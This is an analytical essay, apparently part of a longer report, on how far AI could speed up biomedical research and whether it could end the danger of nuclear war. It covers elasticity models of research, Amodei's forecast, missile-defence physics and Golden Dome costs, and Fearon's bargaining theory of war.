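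With an elasticity of 2, a thousand times more thinking and no experiments at all would produce 250 times today's output. This is hard to believe in biology, since no amount of thought reveals a patient's blood group. An elasticity above 1 could still hold over a limited range, for example while better planning cuts the number of experiments from 400 to 100.

### Weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the two groups' very different economic growth forecasts largely to "weak links", tasks that limit the overall result no matter how well the others go. In the formula, weak links correspond to an elasticity below 1.

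The economist Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He uses an elasticity of about 0.5, which he and a colleague had estimated as typical of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They based that estimate on how people combine in teams, so it is only indirect evidence about how thinking combines with experiments. Jones also points out that computers now take a minute to do statistical calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match.

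In his model, laboratories spend a third of their money on equipment and other non-staff costs and the rest on people. If equipment became infinitely good at everything it does now, and people kept all their tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If machines also took over a quarter of people's tasks, research could go up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, up to 225 times. The maximum speedup is 1/(⅔ρ)², where ρ is the share of their present tasks that people keep. Taking over more tasks therefore speeds up research much more than getting better at a few.

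The formula contains a square because laboratories move the money they save to the tasks that are still slow. Money can't make cells divide faster, so where the remaining tasks consist of waiting, the limits would be closer to 1.5, 2 and 15. The model also optimistically assumes that every piece of equipment becomes infinitely good, including microscopes and centrifuges. If only half of the non-staff tasks improve in this way, the 2.25 falls to 1.44. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development.

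He adds that health has weak links of its own, because a person needs many organs to work at once. Demographers estimate that ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years to US life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy with an elasticity of 0.3. Studies of how machines replace workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower. They note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If AI continues past trends, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines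 have taken over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and its measure of past automation relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when.

These results carry over to medicine only in part. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that computers can calculate very fast, but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence would remove that weak link, since deciding what to test is thinking. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all the desk work of science better and more cheaply than people. It then looks for the remaining bottlenecks in institutional decisions and in choosing what to pursue, getting access to the physical world and checking results.

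*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) comes closer to measuring how easily thinking can replace experiments, though in AI research rather than biology. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was about zero.

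In the formula above, a thousand times more thinking would give a 330-fold gain with the first estimate and none with the second. The study had only 27 data points, and it assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. If economists can't settle the number for AI research, even with figures for wages and computing, nobody should be confident about it for biology.

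Others choose a value in between. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because staff account for about 70% of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking then gives about 126 times as much research effort (1,000 to the power 0.7). The paper forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade. According to the paper, a fixed lag of a few years before research pays off would delay this progress but not prevent it. A long trial has the same effect if many treatments go through trials at once.

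### Amodei's forecast

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He proposed asking about the returns to intelligence in each field, and listed five things that limit them:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
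- the need for data
- the complexity of some systems, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He thinks only the laws of physics are absolute limits. He expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around the others over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with experiments in a dish.

His main forecast is that such an AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, often new tools such as CRISPR, that are made about once a year. He argues that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years after they became possible. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another,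 so many can happen at once. He doubts a century of progress could fit into one year, because researchers must repeat some experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish a factor of ten. Successful scientists may keep succeeding partly because they attract money and good students. The CRISPR example is weaker than Amodei suggests. He writes that people had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing. Biologists found the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody proposed that they belonged to an immune system until around 2005. Experiments confirmed it only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing result. The proposal came from comparing sequences in databases, so someone better at analyzing that data could have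 saved some of the time.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) tries to explain the factor of ten with Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight that must come one step at a time, speeding up only the routine work gives at most a tenfold gain. But nobody has measured these shares. A superintelligence would speed up the insight too, while much of the routine work is waiting for cells and animals.

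Benjamin Jones calculates that with an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinitely intelligent AI cannot speed up research tenfold unless it takes over about half of the tasks people now do. Amodei would probably accept this condition, since he expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or by instructing people.

The forecast also depends on short trials. Amodei assumes about a year for each drug and "a few tries". Three tries in a row would then take three years, but they would take 25 at the present median of 8.3 years in trials. Companies could instead test several drugs at the same time. If each had the usual 7.9% chance of approval, ten drugs would have a 56% chance of at least one approval. The true figure would be lower, because drugs for the same disease are often based on the same theory and fail together.

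His own example shows how hard it is to go much faster. He writes that the Covid vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months. Moderna's final trial counted no Covid cases for the first six weeks, so a two-month schedule would have left about 18 days for everything else.

### Whether the forecast is too fast

Amodei has a large commercial interest in these claims. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic has been hiring biologists and buying biotechnology companies, and it recently sold shares to the public. That interest is a reason to look closely at how the wording of the forecast has changed, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

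In August 2026, Amodei called it a fair criticism that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said they would win people's trust by actually curing cancer, not by advertising. In September, he repeated the forecast of 5 to 10 years after Claude found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The mechanism would be the kind of tool his essay relies on, if it works.

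In a November video for investors, Amodei went further, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He had counted from the arrival of a very powerful AI in the essay and called his predictions guesses, but in the video he seems to count from now. The founders say only that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases in their letter to investors.

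Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that this is impossible within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objects that cancer is more than one disease and calls the part about mental illness "absolute fantasy". The MIT Technology Review article argues that no algorithm can skip the roughly seven years a new drug spends in human testing. It notes that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November but has not yet begun a trial in people. Pfizer's chief scientist, Chris Boshoff, describes AI as "creeping into everything" and hopes to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials.

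Some cures are still possible within a decade, despite the seven years. A drug that spends 8.3 years in trials could finish by November 2036 if it entered them by the middle of 2028, and a drug with a very large effect could start later. But making four groups of diseases "relics" would take hundreds of such drugs, and nearly all of them would have to work the first time and then reach patients everywhere. A dementia drug that people must start in middle age could not finish its trial in that time without a reliable surrogate endpoint. The critics are very probably right about this version of the claim. Their case against the essay is weaker, because the essay starts its timeline later and predicts that trials will change.

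Amodei is also optimistic about what happens after approval. He writes that people generally use new medicines once they exist, which isn't true of some other technologies. This holds in rich countries, but the smallpox vaccine took nearly two centuries to reach everyone.

### Whether the forecast is too small

Some people who expect superintelligence think Amodei's forecast is far too modest. They say he describes AI only somewhat smarter than the best people and gives no reason why progress would stop there. Human brains differ greatly in ability even though they all run on about 20 watts, which suggests to these critics that much greater intelligence is possible. They also doubt that anyone can be sure a bottleneck is unavoidable, since AI could put more thought into getting around it than all of humanity has put into anything.

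Amodei answers part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep getting smarter, probably by helping to build its successors, but thinks other limits will increasingly determine what it achieves. He would be right if the elasticity were below 1, because the gain from extra intelligence would then level off. Neither he nor his critics have offered measurements to show whether it is below 1.

In another footnote, Amodei writes that the pace he predicts is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb, and that a "tame" future is good for that reason. So he is partly forecasting how much change people will accept, which makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. He has also said in an interview that an AI that did not have to care about people could go to Mars and build its own factories.

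The critics' best argument is that a superintelligence would also increase the number of experiments. It could design robots that build laboratories, and those laboratories could build more robots. If thinking and experiments both increased a thousandfold, output would rise a thousandfold at any elasticity, and the weak-link models would no longer imply a low limit. But if a treatment for ageing took ten years to show a benefit, running more experiments at once would not produce the first result any sooner.

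## Nuclear war and whether defences could stop the missiles

One way to end the danger of nuclear war would be to make nuclear weapons useless. If AI could design a defence that did this, governments would not have to change how they behave. President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists in 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States had by then been working on missile defence for decades. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the country has spent more than $500 billion on it so far, and write that no system has yet shown it could stop even one missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

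### The three phases of flight

Lamb and Grego, both physicists, also led the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop long-range missiles from North Korea. Such a missile's flight to Boston would take about 40 minutes and have three phases.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
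| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warhead is still on the missile | Interceptors must start nearby and leave almost at once |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts | Decoys travel along with the warhead |
| Terminal, falling through the air | Less than a minute | The air strips away light decoys in the last ten seconds or so | Each site can protect only a small area, such as one city |

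To hit a missile in its boost phase, an interceptor on a ship or aircraft typically has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point. Missiles flying from North Korea to the United States soon pass over China, where American interceptors can't be stationed. To protect Boston from the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean missile, an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. For a missile launched from northern North Korea, the physicists found no safe place from which even a fast interceptor, fired as early as possible, could do this.

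Space has no air to slow anything down, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon, or explode another warhead early. A one-megaton explosion at a height of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, making it hard for radars to track anything behind it.

The current American system operates in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and it hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. When engineers included decoys in a test, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for that difference.

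### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites pass over China and Russia freely, so putting interceptors in orbit would solve the problem of where to base them. But a satellite doesn't stay above one place, so the defence would need enough of them to always have one nearby.

The American Physical Society assumes that an orbiting interceptor could leave 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18 takes off and would have to hit it within 165 seconds of takeoff. At 4 km a second, the interceptor could travel 4 × 120 = 480 km in the 120 seconds between, so it could cover a circle of π × 480², or about 724,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so keeping every point within reach of one interceptor would take about 700 interceptors.

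This calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to pick up speed, the height of its orbit and the overlaps between circles, but it also covers the poles, which a real system could leave out. The physicists' own, more careful estimate is at least 1,600 interceptors for a single Hwasong-18, or 3,600 if commanders get 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Even that leaves Alaska and the northern cities undefended. North Korea's older Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for almost five minutes, so 400 interceptors would be enough for one.

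Stopping ten Hwasong-18s launched together from one area would take about 16,000 interceptors, because each interceptor can hit only one missile and nearly all of them would be out of range. The physicists estimate that a system able to stop ten Hwasong-15s, which are easier to intercept, with 30 seconds to decide, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. Adding another missile costs the attacker about $20 million. The defender's cost per missile would be lower if the launch sites were far apart, since more of the interceptors would be within range of a missile.

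### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, would use interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants to start with a much more modest goal, defending against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on America's leaders. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon aims to have a first version working by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

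Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Orbiting interceptors account for about 60% of that. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has put the cost as high as $3.6 trillion (Wilkins, 2026, *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*).

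Guetlein replies that outsiders just multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on Golden Dome's design, so outsiders can't easily tell what the $185 billion would buy. Guetlein has told Congress that the orbiting interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable.

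Even the budget office's expensive design, with 7,800 satellites, could engage only about ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the system still might not stop a major attack by a country such as Russia.

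Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect about a fifth of such satellites to fall out of orbit or fail each year, so the Pentagon would have to replace around 1,560 of the 7,800 annually. They also suspect that the budget office assumed interceptors would leave about 15 seconds after a launch, which may partly explain why its design needs only about half as many as the physicists' 16,000.

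### Stopping every warhead

Suppose an enemy fires 100 warheads and the defence stops each one with probability 0.99. The chance that none gets through is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the defence stops each with probability 0.999, the chance rises to 90%, but against 1,000 warheads it falls back to 37%. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that a single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total. One warhead exploding over a major city could kill a million people.

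Engineers hope to reach such high probabilities by using several layers of defence. If three layers each stop 90% of warheads and fail for unrelated reasons, only 0.1³, or one in a thousand, gets through. The present American system hits about 55% of its targets in tests, so firing four interceptors at each target should raise the chance of a hit to 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96%. But if all four home in on the same decoy balloon, they all miss the warhead. At four interceptors per object, the system would also run out after firing at eleven objects, whether or not any of them was a warhead.

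An imperfect defence could still save a great many lives. With a 0.99 chance of stopping each warhead, it would let through an average of one of the 100 in the example. A good defence might well stop a single missile launched by accident. But it would not make nuclear weapons useless, because an enemy could still threaten to destroy a city or two.

Israel's success against non-nuclear missiles can be misleading about defence against nuclear ones. In April 2024 Israel and its allies stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of the Iranian ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage, but the same number of nuclear warheads would have been a catastrophe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* adds that the record of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is no evidence that Golden Dome would work.

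### What better AI could improve

Better AI could probably tell warheads from decoys more often, by noticing small differences in temperature or wobble that today's programs miss. But it can only use differences that a sensor records. If the warhead is in one of twenty balloons that look identical to every sensor, a superintelligence, like anyone else, has a one-in-twenty chance of picking the right one. It might think of a new way to measure them, as American researchers did in the 1980s when they studied firing beams of particles at the objects, since a heavy warhead would give off more radiation than a balloon.

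AI could also make the defence react faster, but the attacker can respond with missiles that burn for less time. Stein and colleagues recall that in 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin thought a missile with one warhead could finish burning in 100 seconds. The table repeats the calculation that gave 700 interceptors.

| Last moment to hit the missile | Interceptor leaves after | Reach | Interceptors needed |
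|---|---|---|---|
| 165 seconds | 45 seconds | 480 km | 700 |
| 165 seconds | 15 seconds | 600 km | 450 |
| 100 seconds | 45 seconds | 220 km | 3,400 |
| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 340 km | 1,400 |
| 100 seconds | 0 seconds | 400 km | 1,000 |

Even if an AI reacted the instant the faster missile took off, the defence would need more interceptors than it needs when it reacts to today's missile after 45 seconds. Reacting within 15 seconds would also leave no time for anyone to check the target, so the system might shoot down a peaceful space launch.

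Faster interceptors would reach further, but they need far more fuel, including fuel to lift the extra fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that an interceptor travelling at 9.9 km a second would weigh nearly 20 tons, compared with about 0.4 tons for the one in the physicists' study. It would reach two and a half times as far, so the defence would need only a sixth as many interceptors, but together they would weigh roughly eight times as much.

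AI may have its largest effect on cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. He relies partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 50% to 70% of their money on research and administration and the rest on building and launching. AI might largely take over the research and administration, but even if that work cost nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall also requires much cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible because design and testing make up most of the price of many parts. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

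Suppose he is right and interceptors also become as cheap per tonne as Starlink communications satellites. By the physicists' figures, Starlink prices alone would cut the cost of stopping one more Hwasong-15 to about $1 billion, or 50 times the price of the missile. Tenfold savings from AI would then lower the ratio to five, but for the faster Hwasong-18 it would still be over 30. These ratios assume that the attacker gets no savings from AI.

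Lasers could avoid the problem of travel time. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile up to about 300 km away by heating it for 5 to 20 seconds. The lasers now on some American destroyers have about a fiftieth of that power. The society doesn't expect suitable lasers within 15 years, but they wouldn't break any known law of physics, and a superintelligence might design one sooner.

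So physics does not rule out a good missile defence. The more lasting difficulty is that the enemy can choose another way to attack. Russia is already developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, partly to get around American defences. A tumour also evolves in response to treatment, but blindly, whereas a rival government can study the defence and plan how to defeat it, perhaps with its own AI.

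### Whether anyone could trust the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist, advised Reagan's missile defence programme on software until he resigned in 1985. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his view that nobody could ever assume the programs would work when a salvo of nuclear missiles arrived. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that programmers would not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and could not test the system under real conditions. He added that large programs usually become reliable because people use them and correct the errors they find, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could do this.

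Another way to find errors now is to have a computer check a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires for every input. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, after about twenty person-years of work. AI can now write proofs about real software much faster. According to the blog Wordyard (2007), Parnas doubted that anyone could do this for a system as large as missile defence. That doubt is weaker now that AI can write, and computers can check, proofs far too long for any person to read.

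Two failures of the American Patriot system in the 1991 Gulf War show how far this answers his objection. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored a tenth with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. An Iraqi Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. One battery therefore looked for a Scud in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. A proof could have exposed this error, provided the specification required the system to run for 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at a time.

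Patriot also had trouble because Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up as they fell, and the warheads swerved unpredictably among the pieces. Proving the software correct would not have helped, because nobody had included this behaviour in the specification. Machine-checking software therefore addresses much of Parnas's worry about programming errors, but not his worry about an unknown enemy.

Tests can't remove that worry either. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons. They do not show how the system would cope with hundreds of real missiles. To be 95% confident that a defence works at least 99.9% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. Each flight test now costs $200 million to $300 million, so that many would cost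 $600 billion to $900 billion. Even then, the enemy could have decoys that none of the tests included.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

AI could also help the side that strikes first. Nuclear states deter each other largely through second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They protect it by hiding some weapons on submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes the credibility of second strike in its assessment of the risks from AI.

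Pimpale gives reasons to worry. Satellites with radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers might detect a stationary one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones steered by AI could then follow the submarine. The same radar satellites could find trucks carrying missiles. A country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford all of this and thousands of interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its attack.

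In a first strike, unlike in missile defence, the attacker has to succeed every time, because any weapon that survives can be fired back. If the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A single surviving submarine might fire 100 warheads, and a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through. The attacker would also have to destroy the victim's missile trucks and underground silos before anyone could fire from them.

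The victim can respond too, for example by building decoy trucks or sending its submarines deeper. If sea water removes 3% of a laser beam every metre, a submarine that dives another 100 metres adds 200 metres to the light's round trip, so only about 1/440 as much light returns. AI could extract more from a faint signal, but it would have to overcome that loss, which would probably be greater in murkier water. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed the subject with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence.

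The sceptics seem right that a reliable first strike is a long way off. Pimpale himself presents it as a possibility for the 2030s, and only for a country whose rivals cannot keep up. But the danger starts before any country can carry out such a strike. A government that fears losing its submarines has reason to build more weapons, or to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. It might also attack its rival's satellites or data centres while it still can.

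An imperfect missile defence can have the same effect. A hundred good interceptors would achieve little against 500 missiles, but might stop most of the 20 that survived a first strike. The American Physical Society warns that American interceptors could come to outnumber the Chinese missiles left after such an attack, which gives China a reason to build more missiles. A defence becomes decisive only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals begin to react as soon as they see it coming. A country that somehow developed both a perfect defence and the ability to carry out a perfect first strike might be able to disarm everyone else without a war, but the years before it had both could be very dangerous.

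### Why harm can be easier than protection

How hard a goal is depends partly on whether every one of many attempts has to work or only one. A country defending its cities has to stop every warhead, while its enemy needs only one to get through. Similarly, a drug has to leave thousands of the body's processes working, while a poison needs to stop only one essential process. A drug company also spends years proving that its product is safe, which someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to do.

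The limits on what AI can solve are therefore poor evidence that it can't do great harm. An AI that could neither cure dementia nor protect a city from missiles might still help someone start a war or build a terrible weapon. Chaos and missing data offer less protection than they seem to, because wrecking a system usually takes less knowledge than controlling it.

This does not prove that an AI could destroy humanity. Killing everyone is more like a first strike because, unlike killing millions, it would have to succeed everywhere, including against people who were hiding or fighting back.

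## Nuclear war and whether AI could keep leaders from starting it

Missile defence looks unlikely to make nuclear weapons useless, so an important question is whether AI could help leaders avoid using them. Answering it requires some understanding of why states fight. War destroys things both sides value, so both would usually do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome the war would bring.

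### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave an influential account of this puzzle. States A and B want the same prize, such as territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of the prize. A can therefore expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both do better than war under any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B.

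If A would win with probability 0.6 and war would do 0.1 of damage to A and 0.2 to B, A can expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.2. Both sides do better than they would in war under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.8. The width of this range, 0.3, is the total damage from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

If a nuclear war would do each side ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, either side would do better to give up the whole prize than to fight. But this means each can gain by frightening the other. Suppose a threat will either win one side half the prize or start the war. A leader who weighs only these two results will make the threat if the chance of war is below about 4.8%, where the expected loss (0.048 × 10) roughly equals the expected gain (0.952 × 0.5). Fifteen threats at that level of risk would give a better than even chance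 of a war that neither side wanted.

Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational, or who benefit from a war while others suffer the consequences. A good adviser might help an irrational leader, but a leader who benefits may already understand what the war would do. Fearon then asks what stops the remaining leaders from finding or keeping a bargain.

### Secrets and bluffs

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.2, B will offer A at most 0.4 of the prize, while A still wants at least 0.5. Better analysis by each side would remove some of these disagreements, since perfectly rational analysts with the same facts should reach the same estimate, but states keep many of the relevant facts secret.

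Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe what it might say about its chances, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state gains from sounding determined whether or not it would fight, so its rival learns little from words alone. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but it also makes war more likely.

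An AI could probably uncover some secrets, but not all. When American military chiefs urged President Kennedy to attack Cuba in October 1962, they did not know that Soviet forces there had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. An AI with the same reconnaissance photographs might have taken the possibility more seriously, but it could not have been sure.

An AI mediator may be unable to prevent a war even if both sides can tell it their secrets. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, and only A knows which. If they fight, each side will lose the equivalent of 0.05 of what is in dispute. If the mediator gives a strong A more than a weak one, a weak A will claim to be strong, so an offer that always keeps the peace must be the same in both cases. A strong A will accept no less than 0.85, which is its chance of winning minus its losses from war. B knows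 only that A's average chance is 0.6, so it will give up at most 0.65. No offer satisfies both, however intelligent the mediator is.

This limits what mediation can achieve, but only when the losses from war are small compared with the uncertainty. If each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, any offer between 0.7 and 0.8 would work. Each side would lose far more in a nuclear war, so a mediator should have a wide range of workable offers. A mediator would also avoid the problem if it could inspect A's forces instead of taking A's word.

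### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, but only 0.4 if B struck first. With the same costs as before, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.7, and B only if A gets at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Understanding the situation better does not help, because both sides already understand it. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars, but thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle. Technology that threatens a rival's second strike therefore makes bargaining harder.

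War can also start because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. Suppose A's chance of defeating B will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 next year and stay there, and both states value each year 10% less than the year before. Holding the prize for good is then worth ten times as much as holding it for one year. Suppose also that B would lose the equivalent of two years of the prize by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 years' worth. If B waits, A will next year offer only what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Even if A gives up the whole prize this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B. In Fearon's model, B therefore does better to attack now, even if it does not fear an invasion, because it would have to accept worse peace terms once A is stronger.

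A country pulling ahead in AI could give its rivals a reason to attack before it grows stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this can remove that reason. Sharing AI systems might have this effect, but only if the rival could confirm that it was getting the real ones.

The last possible cause of war Fearon considers is a prize that nobody can divide, but he finds this less convincing. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, but states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Mafia families have even used lotteries to share out building contracts. An AI adviser could be very useful here, because it might find trades that nobody had considered. Often, though, a leader can't accept a deal because the public at home would reject it. A lottery also works only if the loser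 keeps the promise to accept the result.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, even an excellent AI adviser could not tell which crisis would lead to war, though it could still reduce the chance of war in each.

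### False alarms and accidents

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. An essay in Quillette (2026) gives this as an example of a danger that persists even when relations between states are calm.

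Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. This would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because officers would have more reason to believe the false alarms that remained. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. An alarm then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance rises to about one in 11. Officers would see a false alarm every 270 years or so instead of every three, but if they became a hundred times as likely to act on each one, the risk of acting on a false alarm would be the same as before. Engineers also could not train the AI on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been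 none.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if launched from a nearby submarine. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. An AI that checked the evidence faster could give a leader more of that time to think. But a leader whose submarines can retaliate after any attack could more simply wait to see whether the missiles are real.

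In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Safety devices can add to the problem because they are more parts that can interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this argument against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, near a radar station it was watching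 for signs of a Soviet attack. If the bomber, itself a safety measure, had hit the station, the crash could have looked like an attack.

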